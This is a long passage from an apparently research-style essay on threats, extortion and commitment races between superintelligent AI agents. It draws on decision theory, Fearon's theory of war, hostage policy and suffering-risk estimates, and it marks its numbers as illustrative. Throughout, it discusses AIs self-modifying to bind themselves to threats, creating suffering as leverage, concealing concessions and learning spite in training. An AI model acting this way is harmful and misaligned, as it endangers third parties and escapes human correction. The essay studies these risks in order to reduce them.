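The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls functional decision theory's advice in blackmail cases "insane". His complaint is easy to understand once B already faces the subagent. By following that advice, B would accept −0.5 instead of 0.105 for the sake of a prediction that A has already got wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar puzzle by saying that agents disposed to give in at such moments fare worse overall, because good predictors treat them accordingly. That is a good answer when the threatener is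 a good predictor, but not when it made no prediction.

### A threatener that ignores the policy

A might bind itself to the threat without considering how B will respond. Suppose some share of possible threateners are stubborn in this way, and the others threaten only agents that would concede. B can't tell which kind it will meet. The table gives the largest share of stubborn threateners at which refusing is still B's better policy, again with a harm of 100 for each unit A spends. The figures are illustrative.

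| Resources A commits | B if it concedes | B if it refuses a stubborn threatener | Refusing is better if the stubborn share is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.105 | −0.5 | 45% |
| 0.02 | 0 | −1.5 | 29% |
| 0.10 | 0 | −9.5 | 6% |

Under functional decision theory, whether refusal is B's best policy depends on which threateners B expects to meet. Conceding can be the better choice when a threatener is stubborn and its threat is terrible, so the theory does not require B to refuse every threat.

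The LessWrong post *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's general argument for refusing. He says a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, because it could always behave like one. An agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of mutually beneficial trade, but not from being able to respond to threats. He makes an exception for opponents who accept losses to punish a particular way of making decisions.

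But A can behave like a rock too, as DiGiovanni replies in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). B hopes that A will choose the best response to B's policy. But B chose that policy without regard to A's, to avoid being exploited, and A may reason in the same way. The two are then playing Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Each does best by driving straight while the other swerves, and both do worst if neither swerves.

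DiGiovanni thinks that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, and that very aggressive demands won't be the norm because they are risky. But DiGiovanni finds the usual arguments for confidence weak because they require nearly all powerful agents to settle on the same way of bargaining. Two agents that share a decision theory may still model their situation differently or start with different expectations about their rivals. An AI might also have to make bargaining decisions before it had become especially good at them.

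B's position is worse in the running example because B would lose more than A if both held firm. A would lose 0.11 compared with dropping its threat and merging on even terms, while B would lose 0.605 compared with giving in. A high harm-to-cost ratio therefore makes it easier for A to hold firm. In a comment on a LessWrong post about threats, someone from the Center on Long-Term Risk suggested that cooperation among potential targets might tip the balance towards refusal, but said that other factors could favour threateners. In a merger between two lone rivals, B has no other targets to cooperate with.

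Yudkowsky and Martín Soto, a researcher on decision theory, debated a related point under Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Yudkowsky argued that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the agent must still decide in advance how much its actions will depend on what it learns about its rival. The more they depend on it, the better the agent can avoid clashes, but the easier it is to exploit. Soto knows of no rule for striking this balance that works whatever the agent believes, and agents with different beliefs may clash.

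Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem. Turning the solar system into computers gets easier as an AI becomes more capable, but beating a copy of itself at Go does not. Bargaining between superintelligences seems to Soto more like Go, because each side gets better both at cooperating and at finding ways to take a little more. This argument shows only that cooperation between superintelligences isn't guaranteed, not that it would fail.

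B could also commit too early to refusing, for example before it had thought of threateners that don't make predictions. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a post on how agents should handle possibilities they haven't yet thought of, warns that early AGIs may feel pressure to commit while they are aware of too little. It proposes that an agent reconsider its plan when it becomes aware of something new. But if B's policy is open to revision, A has a reason to look for information that would change it.

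### Making the refusal known

Refusal deters only a threatener that can recognise it. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Blackmail, continued*, one participant imagined 10 agents who refuse blackmail living among 1,000 who don't. A blackmailer who can't tell them apart will threaten everyone, because nearly all of them will give in. Even a blackmailer who can tell them apart may worry that sparing the refusers will encourage the others to refuse.

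In a merger, A has only one target, B, and can examine it much more closely. But any target would want A to think it will refuse to give in, so A has little reason to believe B when it says so. B would need the same sort of proof that A needs for its threat, such as inspectable code or a visible change of goals. Whichever agent proves its commitment first has the advantage.

Refusal also fails against a threatener that has other reasons to carry out its threat, such as a reputation to build or a self-imposed aversion to breaking its word. Following through only has to benefit A enough to make up for the 0.11.

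### Giving in some of the time

B can give in to threats some of the time, rather than always or never. Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* describes a method from a story by Yudkowsky. Two players divide $10 as the first proposes if the second accepts, and otherwise both get nothing. If the first player offers $4 instead of the fair $5, the second accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player then expects slightly less than the $5 a fair offer would have earned, while the second still gets $4 most of the time instead of nothing.

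Samin applies the method to a game of Chicken where a fair compromise is worth 2 to each player, driving straight while the other swerves is worth 5, and a crash is worth -100 to each. Against a player who has committed to driving straight, the method is to swerve 97% of the time. The 3% chance of a crash is enough to make committing worse for that player than the fair compromise.

The method works much less well against disvalue threats, because A loses little when B refuses. In the running example, B would have to keep A's expected payoff below the fair 0.6, so it could concede at most 18% of the time. If A threatened anyway, B's expected payoff would be about −0.39, hardly better than the −0.5 from always refusing. If A used the same threat to demand only 0.7, B could concede about half the time. The method also requires B to know A's payoffs fairly well. Samin advises an agent that knows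 nothing about them to refuse.

Second offers cause another difficulty, which Samin discussed with commenters. A player could propose keeping $9, see it accepted half the time, and propose an even split whenever it was rejected, for an expected $7. The second player could prevent this by also rejecting the later, fair offer, but the first player might have an honest reason for making it, such as new information about what the deal is worth. Samin suggests bargaining until the other side has made its best offer and only then deciding at random whether to accept. In a merger, however, refusing a fair second offer would forfeit the gains from merging.

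### Where the line falls

B needs to refuse threats but accept hard bargains, because an agent that refused everything unpleasant would make no deals. The payoffs alone don't always distinguish the two. A commenter under *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, another LessWrong post, pointed out that refraining from harm looks exactly like doing good unless you have some idea of what would have happened otherwise. For example, your neighbour could claim to be doing you a favour by not blowing up your car. The commenter suspected that "don't respond to blackmail" relies mostly on intuition about which cases count as blackmail.

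A commenter on Samin's post proposed that a "threat" is not really a threat if the other party would want to carry it out anyway. For example, a bank that says it will repossess the house of someone who stops paying the mortgage is describing what it would do in its own interest, and a borrower who ignored it on principle would lose the house. Samin agreed, provided nobody had shaped the other party to have those interests in order to influence the target.

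That condition matters a lot for agents that can rewrite themselves. If A asks for a larger share in return for cleaning up an industry that causes suffering, A may have chosen that industry, or made itself want it, to gain leverage. To rule this out, B would need a reliable history of A's decisions, including any that A had reason to hide.

Another commenter asked about a boulder rolling towards a car. Any sensible driver swerves, because the boulder isn't trying to get anything, but this gives an extortionist a reason to look like a boulder. Companies do something similar when they assign complaints to staff who have no authority to negotiate. Samin's answer is that a driver should swerve for natural boulders but not for ones that someone rolled to make drivers swerve, which is sound advice if the driver can tell them apart.

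Even honest agents could disagree about which demands are extortion, because they may disagree about what a fair split is or what each would have done without the other. If B thinks 0.6 is a fair share for A, and A sincerely believes that its contribution to the merger deserves 0.7, B may see A's firm demand as attempted extortion. Under a strict policy of refusal, both would then lose the merger, although nobody had made a threat. A more lenient policy would let extortionists present their demands as sincere disagreements about fairness.

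### Hostages and declared refusal

B's loss of 1 measures only how bad it is, by B's own values, for A to carry out its threat. The suffering would fall on beings who had no say in B's policy, so a policy of refusal risks their welfare as well as B's. If B cares about them less than they care about themselves, it will refuse more readily than they would want.

Governments face a similar choice when terrorists take their citizens hostage. The United States has long said that it makes no concessions. RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) traces this policy to a crisis in Sudan, in which terrorists demanded the release of Sirhan Sirhan, the assassin of Senator Robert Kennedy. President Nixon, answering a question at a press conference, said that the government would not give in to blackmail, and this became general policy. Hours after news of his answer reached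 Sudan, the terrorists murdered two Americans and a Belgian official.

There is little evidence that the policy deters kidnapping. In the 1970s, RAND researchers compared governments' negotiating policies with later hostage-taking and found little correlation. Brian Jenkins returned to the subject in RAND's *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), which covers 45 years of kidnappings. Most of the research he reviewed casts doubt on deterrence, though one study concluded that paying ransoms would have led to more kidnappings of Americans. At a conference that The Times of Israel covered, Jenkins called the evidence for deterrence "meager and unconvincing".

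*American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die Than Other Western Hostages*, from the think tank New America, draws on records from the nonprofit Hostage US, press reports, government documents and academic studies. It reports that jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from European Union countries, but only one in three Britons and one in four Americans. Several European governments have repeatedly paid ransoms, while the American and British governments refuse to. The researchers found no evidence that refusal made Americans or Britons less likely to become hostages. These figures don't establish that refusal caused all of the difference in survival, since some groups may have been more likely both to kill their captives and to hold Americans.

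Others blame concessions. Noronha (2024), in *Rethinking U.S. Hostage Policy in Gaza and Beyond*, reports that incidents in which hostile governments and terrorist groups took Americans hostage rose by 175% in a decade, even before the Hamas attack of October 2023. He argues that successive administrations encouraged this by rewarding hostage-takers with political and monetary concessions. American Security Project's *Hostage Diplomacy* suggests otherwise, noting that more Americans than citizens of any other state became hostages between 2001 and 2016, despite the policy of refusing concessions. Neither count is strong evidence, because a rise over time may have many causes and a country's total depends partly on how many of its citizens travel to dangerous places.

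These studies test a declared policy more than one that kidnappers fully believed. The United States has swapped prisoners while refusing ransoms, and a future president can abandon a policy that an earlier one announced. Kidnappers may also take whichever foreigners they can find, or want publicity as much as money. A superintelligence that could inspect its rival's commitments would be easier to deter. The hostage record is more useful as a warning that when refusal doesn't deter kidnappers, the captives suffer.

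### Laws against threats

Threatening a criminal act, especially violence, is often itself a crime, as MacAskill and Moorhouse explain in a note to *Convergence and Compromise*. Most legal systems also recognise duress, in which someone enters a contract unwillingly or with no reasonable alternative. Blackmail laws typically depend on a threat of harm or damage to the victim.

A merger would weaken these protections. A court can set aside a contract signed under duress because both parties still exist and the court can return what changed hands. After a merger, there may be no separate B to complain and no court strong enough to undo the deal. Prohibition would have to stop the threat before the merger.

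Penalties for making threats may also fail against agents that refuse to give in to threats, because a penalty is itself a threat. Samin accepts that prisons can stop offenders from committing further crimes, but holds that punishment meant purely as a deterrent would not work on smarter agents. A commenter objected that a smart person should take the law's penalties seriously, because the state has good reason to carry them out as an example to others. If Samin is right, a ban on threats would have to rely more on the parties' agreement or on physical prevention than on fear of punishment.

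Lawmakers can instead forbid the target to pay, as Italy and Colombia did with ransoms. According to Chatham House's *‘We do not negotiate with terrorists’*, families reported fewer kidnappings as a result and lost the support of the state, so the authorities knew less about how common kidnapping was. Superintelligent rivals might be easier to monitor than families, but B would still have a strong motive to hide a concession that prevented something it abhorred.

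MacAskill and Moorhouse say it isn't obvious that a legal system which reliably prevented value-destroying threats would be agreeable to everyone and stable. An agent with little to fear from others' threats has as little reason to sign a ban as to accept a threat-resistant bargaining rule. If it did sign, the ban would hold only if the agent stayed weaker than whoever enforced it or couldn't go back on its word. They expect superintelligence to make ironclad contracts possible, which would help hold the agent to the ban but wouldn't give it a reason to sign. They still think society should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires large sacrifices.

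## Why threats are carried out even when both sides lose

When A carries out its threat because B refused, both end up worse off than they had to be. In the running example, which uses invented numbers, A ends up with 0.49 and B with −0.5. A merger would have given them 1.2 to divide, and many ways of dividing it would have left both better off. If the agents are well informed, they can see this before B refuses, so it is puzzling that they would ever let it happen.

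Wars raise the same puzzle. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagined two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Each could instead pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69. Fearon showed that such settlements always exist if both sides lose something by fighting, neither side likes gambling, and the stakes can be divided finely enough. He set aside wars started by irrational leaders, or by leaders who leave the losses to their soldiers and citizens, and asked what could still make rational states fight.

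### Fearon's explanations of war

One of the three explanations Fearon considered is that the stakes may be indivisible, like the Spanish throne, the immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War. He found this the least convincing, because states can compensate the loser with money, trade one issue for another, or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to allocate construction contracts. Clifton's 2022 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, adds that a lottery works only if the loser will honour the result. Agents that can make binding commitments could commit to this, which mostly removes this cause of conflict.

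Another explanation is that the parties can't commit to a peaceful deal. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other not to. States can have the same problem when power is shifting. A rising state can't credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, so its declining neighbour may prefer to attack now. In 1939 Finland refused to cede tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war.

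A merger would largely solve this problem for superintelligent agents, because the successor would follow the agreed goals no matter how the balance of power might have shifted. But an agent that can bind itself to a treaty can also bind itself to carrying out a threat, which makes threats dangerous. Clifton warns that making commitments more credible could lead agents to carry out more threats and lose more overall, and says that unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk supports this.

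Fearon's remaining explanation is private information. States know more than their rivals do about their own strength and willingness to fight, and they have reasons to misrepresent both. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austria-Hungary threatening Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had reason to talk this way whether or not it would fight. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

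*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that private information and commitment problems are especially likely to cause conflict between humans and AI systems, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and humans can't easily interpret what goes on inside the systems. Two superintelligent agents might be able to inspect each other far better. Clifton gives three reasons why this might not be enough:

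- Redesigning itself to be more transparent may take an agent time that it can't spare while competing with rivals.
- AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine each other or build trustworthy successors.
- Some facts may be too complicated to disclose. For example, the only way to learn how hard a vast civilisation would fight might be to run expensive simulations of it.

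### When the threatener doesn't know how much the target minds

A simple model shows how private information can lead a rational threatener to carry out threats. So far, B's loss from A's threat has been exactly 1. Suppose instead that the loss is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and that only B knows it. A makes a single demand and has bound itself to do the harm if B refuses, at a loss to itself of 0.01. B concedes if the demand is no larger than the loss B would suffer from the harm. For simplicity, the model leaves out the gains from merging, and each unit B gives up is worth one unit to A.

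If A demands *d*, B refuses whenever its loss would be below *d*, which has a probability of *d*. A therefore collects *d* with probability 1 − *d* and loses 0.01 with probability *d*. Its expected gain is

*d* × (1 − *d*) − 0.01 × *d* = 0.99*d* − *d*²

This is largest when *d* is half of 0.99, or 0.495. At that demand:

- B refuses 49.5% of the time.
- A expects to gain about 0.245.
- When B refuses, its loss is somewhere between 0 and 0.495, or 0.2475 on average. Multiplying this by the chance of refusal gives an expected harm of about 0.12.

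A makes the demand knowing it will have to carry out its threat almost half the time. If it demanded 0.1, B would refuse only 10% of the time, but A would expect to gain just 0.089. Powell (2006) describes this as a trade-off between risk and return. States that offer their rivals more are more likely to avoid war, but they keep less for themselves.

The table shows what happens when the threat costs A more or less to carry out. All the figures are illustrative.

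| Cost to A of carrying out the threat | A's best demand | Chance that B refuses | A's expected gain | Expected harm to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 45% | 0.203 | 0.101 |
| 0.01 | 0.495 | 49.5% | 0.245 | 0.123 |
| 0.001 | 0.4995 | 49.95% | 0.250 | 0.125 |

When A would lose less by carrying out its threat, it demands more, so B refuses more often. Threats that would harm B much more than A are therefore both more profitable for A and more likely to end in harm. But the effect levels off quickly, and reducing A's loss below 0.01 changes almost nothing. Fearon proved a general version of the result for a state that makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. If the state would lose little enough from war, its best demand always carries some risk of war.

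The refusal rate is high largely because A knows so little about B's loss. If A knew that the loss was between 0.5 and 1, A would do best to demand 0.5, and B would always comply. The refusals in the model come from targets that would barely mind the harm, and A can't tell them apart from the others.

The result also depends on A having only one chance to make its demand. If A could follow a refusal with a smaller demand, a target that would otherwise have conceded 0.495 might refuse and wait for the better offer. A avoids this by committing to carry out its threat at the first refusal, but then it cannot lower a demand that was too high.

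The harm in this model has a limit, because B never refuses when refusing would hurt it more than giving in. The threats that A carries out each harm B by at most 0.495 by B's own measure, though the beings who suffer might measure the harm very differently. The limit disappears if B refuses as a matter of policy, because B will then sometimes refuse even when the threatened harm to it is severe.

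### What disclosure can and can't fix

Fearon showed that announcements don't reduce the risk of war when the speaker loses nothing by making them. If B could get A to demand less by saying that it would hardly mind the harm, every target would say so, and A would learn nothing from it.

A signal is more convincing if a sensitive target would be unwilling to send it. If A splits its threat into instalments, as Schelling suggested, B could let A carry out the first few to show that it can bear them. This would reveal what B cares about, but only by letting some of the harm happen. Fearon similarly noted that a state may have to run a real risk of war to show its resolve.

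Superintelligent agents might be able to prove their private information. Suppose B can prove, before A sets its demand, that its loss would be only 0.2. A can then demand slightly less than 0.2. B loses slightly less than if it had refused a demand for 0.495, and A collects nearly 0.2 instead of losing 0.01. Every target with a loss below 0.495 has a reason to disclose it. A target with a larger loss keeps quiet, because A would demand more if it knew the loss. A still does best to demand 0.495 from the silent targets, and all of them accept. No threat is carried out, even though about half the possible targets never reveal anything.

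Clifton notes that disclosure can also spread, for the same reason that silence revealed weakness in the castle example. Once the strongest agents have revealed their positions, the next strongest gain by revealing theirs, and so on.

Disclosure may still be dangerous. In 1904, according to Fearon, Russian leaders believed that they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. The Russians would have had no reason to believe this without proof, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have reduced its chances. Similarly, if B is the target of extortion and proves that it hardly minds one kind of harm, A may look for another kind, and the proof may help A find it.

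Clifton proposes that the agents make copies of themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would send back only what the agents need to reach a bargain. An agent could also disclose its secrets on condition that the other commits to a particular agreement and doesn't exploit what it learns. Clifton cites a result from his work with DiGiovanni that agents with these abilities always have an efficient equilibrium. This is a set of strategies that wastes nothing and that no agent would want to abandon alone, but the agents still have to coordinate on it.

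### When two commitments collide

Agents can fight even if they know everything about each other's strength and goals. Fearon assumed that rational states will reach an efficient equilibrium if one exists. Clifton drops this assumption and adds miscoordination as a cause of conflict. Each agent may do what seems best given its guess about what the other will do, and both guesses may be wrong.

DiGiovanni describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either discovers the other's commitment. The demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down.

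An example shows why an agent might take this risk. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, and each can spend 0.01 to do the other a harm of 1. Each can either commit to demanding 60% of the merger's value, with a threat attached, or wait. If both wait, each gets 0.6. If only one commits, it gets 0.72 and the other accepts 0.48. If both commit, both carry out their threats and each ends up with −0.51. Compared with waiting, committing therefore gets an agent 0.12 more if the other waits and 0.99 less if the other has committed too. Committing is worthwhile if the chance that the other has committed is below about 11%.

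If each agent commits with that probability, neither can gain by changing its behaviour, and they collide in about 1.2% of cases. Greedier commitments make collisions much more common. If the only commitment available were to demand 80%, waiting would also be riskier, since the agent that waited might be left with 0.24. Each agent would then commit 32% of the time, and they would collide in about a tenth of cases. These collisions can do far more damage than the refusals in the private-information model, because neither agent still weighs the harm against the demand.

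Each AI could avoid a collision by committing to demand 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni explains that this may not work because if B can see that A will drop its demand when the two conflict, B can make a very high demand without risking a collision. In the illustration, B would gain 0.12 by committing to 60%, or 0.36 by committing to 80%. A can foresee this, so it may prefer a commitment that it can't revoke. Some proposals try to limit the damage from a collision without changing either side's demand.

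Threats can be carried out even when only one side is greedy. DiGiovanni gives an example in which one agent will demand 50% whatever happens, while the other will demand 80% and set off a doomsday device if refused. The first agent's demand seems reasonable, but the two demands are incompatible.

### Races to commit first

Agents have a reason to hurry because committing first is an advantage. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about. He calls them "bullies" because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and "cowards" because they will give in to a credible threat unless they are worried about their reputation. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely control what the other does. In a game of Chicken, the first driver to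 throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

Which agent commits first matters less than what each agent knows. An agent can respond only to commitments it has learned about or inferred by modelling the other agent. An agent that thinks longer may discover a rival's commitment and find that its best response is to give way. Kokotajlo argues that agents therefore have an incentive to commit before they have thought things through, although they would all benefit from learning more first. Each agent weighs this incentive against the value of further thought, but still tends to commit earlier than is best for the group.

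Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat was harmless because she had no way to bind herself to it. An AI that could rewrite its own code might be able to bind itself to an equally foolish threat.

One objection is that people rarely make brutal threats or get into ruinous fights, so AIs may not either. Kokotajlo replies that AIs could make their commitments more extreme and more credible than people can, and that retaliation and reputation may restrain them less. And people do make such threats, especially where no authority exists to stop them.

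Someone might also object that an AI that fell for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other bad arguments of the same form, and would be too foolish to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. He thinks commitment races may matter a great deal but doesn't claim they will lead to disaster by default.

### Disagreement about what is fair

Agents may also fight because each is trying to avoid exploitation. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet, discover that they disagree, and are locked into all-out war.

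These standards can differ widely. In the running example, with A's threat of 0.01 as the fallback, the Nash rule gives A 1.095, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives B about 0.26. If each agent insists on its share under the rule that favors it, their claims total nearly 1.36, but the merger is worth only 1.2. If B refuses to bargain from the threat at all and insists on 0.6, the claims total almost 1.7.

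Intelligence may not settle a disagreement over which rule is fair, because two agents can agree on every fact about their situation, and on what each rule recommends, and still prefer different rules. DiGiovanni thinks that even advanced AIs might fail to agree on what counts as fair. They could still compromise when they met, unless each had already committed to punishing anyone who demanded more than its own standard allowed.

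When honest agents merely refuse each other's demands, they lose only the merger. If they have also committed to punishing such demands, each may see the other's punishment as extortion and punish it in turn.

### Spite and error

Executed threats are puzzling only if carrying them out is a loss for both sides. Clifton describes two kinds of agent for which it might not be. A purely spiteful agent wants to minimise what another agent values. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept anything less than its preferred settlement. Clifton thinks the extreme versions are quite unlikely, but milder ones also make conflict more likely, because they leave fewer settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

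A high harm-to-cost ratio makes even slight spite dangerous. Suppose A values each unit of harm to B at 0.02. Carrying out the threat in the running example would cost A 0.01 and gain it 0.02, so A would do it even without a commitment. With a ratio of 100, any value above 0.01 per unit of harm is enough. But A would then lack the reluctance that Schelling thought a threatener should show, so it would have to commit to holding back if B conceded.

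Training could produce spite by accident. If developers select the AI systems that do best relative to their opponents, a system can rank higher by giving up some of its own score to lower an opponent's by more. Clifton compares this with the evolutionary pressures that some theorists think favour spite in nature. An AI might also learn spite from people, who often assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss. If it mistook this error for a desire to harm others, it might learn that desire.

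Mistakes can also cause a threat to be carried out when nobody wanted that. Even a threatener that predicts its target's policy well will sometimes misjudge it. A subagent with irrevocable orders might also misread B's acceptance or miss a message that arrives just before the deadline. If it wrongly concluded 2% of the time that B had refused, a threat to cause a harm of 1 would do an expected harm of 0.02 even if B always conceded.

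Rational agents could reduce these errors by learning from each other's behaviour. Fearon noted that a rival's stubbornness may mean it is stronger than expected, so a rational leader should lower their estimate of their own chances in a war. He knew of no clear instance of leaders reasoning this way in an international crisis, although they very often revised their views of a rival's willingness to fight. A superintelligence would presumably be better at this, but bargaining against another superintelligence would also be harder.

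### Would superintelligent agents avoid all this?

Optimists reply that agents clever enough to build such commitments could also foresee collisions and avoid them. This reply is strong when the source of conflict is private information. The game theorist John Harsanyi argued that agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs. Two agents that could safely share everything they know would therefore have little left to disagree about, and they have plenty to gain by finding a way to share it.

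The case is weaker for colliding commitments. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, argued that an agent could resist being influenced by a rival's commitments by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitments. Within days, its writer added a note that the argument might have a fatal flaw, but still thought the proposed solution might keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

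An agent that does not simulate its rival faces the trade-off Soto described, becoming harder to exploit but more likely to clash. Clifton concludes that no amount of transparency or credibility entirely removes the risk of such clashes, because agents will sometimes have to commit while uncertain what others have committed to.

DiGiovanni is more hopeful about agents finding ways to soften the consequences, and thinks they probably will by default. But AIs, or the people overseeing them, might make crude commitments early on that rule out better arrangements later. A superintelligence that inherited such a commitment could understand why it was a mistake and still be unable to undo it.

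## How much executed threats could subtract from the value of the future

The running example measures the damage from an executed threat only by A's and B's own values. People who care about the long-run future need to know how much worse such threats could make it as a whole, and how this danger compares with others, such as human extinction.

### Suffering that an agent chooses to create

In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) sorts suffering risks into three groups by their cause. Incidental s-risks come from agents who create suffering as a by-product of pursuing some other goal, as factory farms do on a smaller scale today. Natural s-risks would involve no powerful agents, for instance if animals suffered in the wild on many planets. Agential s-risks come from agents who harm others on purpose, out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge. Baumann puts threats in the agential group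 because the parties to an escalating war might threaten to bring about worst-case outcomes to make the other side yield.

A threatener is unusual in this company because it doesn't want the suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* describes three ways in which AI systems might come to cause suffering deliberately:

- Training might favour systems that like to harm others.
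- A training error might reverse the goal of a system that was supposed to reduce suffering. A bug at OpenAI once had a harmless version of this effect, when a language model learned to produce the outputs that people rated worst.
- AI systems in conflict might create disvalue as a tactic, although none of them wants it and all of them are worse off afterwards.

Only the last of these is an executed threat. Althaus and Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) similarly separates suffering that is useful for an AI's projects from suffering that the AI creates for strategic reasons. Althaus and Gloor expect extortion of this kind when one side in a conflict is compassionate and the other is not. Sotala and Gloor mention blackmail under "mind crime", the mistreatment of minds that an AI creates within its own computations.

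An indifferent agent that creates suffering as a by-product will stop if it finds a more efficient method that causes none. Sotala and Gloor report an argument that people who cause suffering are generally "not evil, just lazy", so meat grown from cells might end factory farming much as machines reduced the demand for slaves. Greater efficiency doesn't prevent executed threats in the same way. A threatener chooses a harm because its target finds it worst, and a more efficient way of causing that harm gives the threatener more leverage.

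If more agents cared about suffering, they would put more effort into removing it from industry, but they would also be easier to extort with threats to cause it. Concern is safer when it spreads to potential threateners, since even a slight aversion to suffering makes such threats less attractive to them.

Sotala and Gloor grade suffering outcomes by how much of the population they affect. An "astronomical" outcome only has to meet their basic definition of an s-risk, so a suffering minority is enough. In a "net" outcome, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time, and in a "pan-generational net" outcome, they do so over all of history. Executed threats would most naturally produce an astronomical outcome. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 article describes a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones, which is an s-risk although almost everyone is happy. If threateners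 filled 1% of such a future with unhappy beings, there would be about 10³³ of them, a hundred million times as many as in that example.

### What happens if 1% of resources go to threats

In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how good the future would be according to the correct moral view, without claiming to know which view that is. Readers who doubt that any view is correct can substitute the values they would hold after careful reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a very good future would most likely come about through trade and compromise between people with different values, so they take seriously the possibility that threats could spoil it.

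The scale comes from a companion essay, Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*. Extinction has a value of 0, the best future that humanity could feasibly achieve has a value of 1, and a "mostly-great" future is worth more than 0.5.

Suppose that agents spend 1% of all resources on carrying out worst-case threats and put the other 99% to the best possible use. If bads and goods weigh the same, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Half of the 0.02 loss is the good those resources could have done, and the other half is the harm they do instead. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the same 1% does 100 × 0.01 = 1 unit of harm, and the future is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than human extinction if extinction is worth 0.

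More generally, if threateners use a share *s* of all resources and bads weigh *w* times as much as goods, the future is worth

1 − *s* × (1 + *w*)

The net value of the future reaches zero when the share of resources used to carry out threats, *s*, is 1 / (1 + *w*), where *w* is the weight of bads relative to goods. If bads and goods weigh the same, threats would have to use half of all resources to cancel out everything good. The share falls to about 9% if bads weigh 10 times as much and to 0.1% if they weigh 1,000 times as much. The weight could reflect a moral belief that suffering matters more than happiness, or the fact that some bads take few resources to create.

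MacAskill and Moorhouse use 1% as an illustration, not an estimate. The loss depends on the share of resources that agents actually spend on harm, which could be far smaller than the share they commit to threats. If agents committed 1% of resources to threats but had to carry out only one threat in a hundred, they would spend 0.01% on harm. The average loss would then be about one percentage point, even if bads weighed 100 times as much as goods.

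The loss also looks too small if we assume that the other 99% of resources would go to the best possible use, which they probably would not. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be. In a future worth 0.1 without threats, spending 1% of resources on harm would reduce the value to 0.089 if bads and goods weigh the same, a loss of about a ninth instead of a fiftieth. Bads would need to weigh only about 10 times as much as goods to bring the total to zero.

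The same effect occurs in the running example, where A's threat also uses 1% of all resources. The result is −0.5 by B's values, much worse than −0.01, because A spends the rest of its half on things worthless to B.

### Which moral views can absorb a small share of threats

The formula treats value as proportional to resources, so putting twice as many resources to their best use is twice as good. On some moral views, value has a ceiling instead. For example, someone might think that a future with a few billion flourishing people is about as good as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that executed threats take up a small but meaningful share of resources and work out what this implies for different moral views.

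The table gives their conclusions, with invented figures to show how each one arises. The figures assume that 1% of resources goes to threats and 99% to the best goods, and that for views with a ceiling, a thousandth of all resources is enough to reach it.

| Ceiling on value? | How goods and bads combine | Do bads weigh heavily? | Illustrative value | Is a mostly-great future likely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
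| Yes | Summed, then capped | No | 1 | Yes |
| Yes | Summed, then capped | Yes (100 times) | Below 0 | No |
| Yes | Capped separately, with an equal floor for bads | No | 0 | No |
| Yes | Goods capped, no floor for bads | No | −9 | No |
| No | Summed | No | 0.98 at most | Uncertain |
| No | Summed | Yes (100 times) | −0.01 at most | No |

Only the view in the top row has a large enough surplus to absorb the threats safely. On that view, society needs just a thousandth of its resources to reach the ceiling and has 98% left after subtracting the harm. In the illustration, bads would have to weigh about 99 times as much as goods to use up the surplus.

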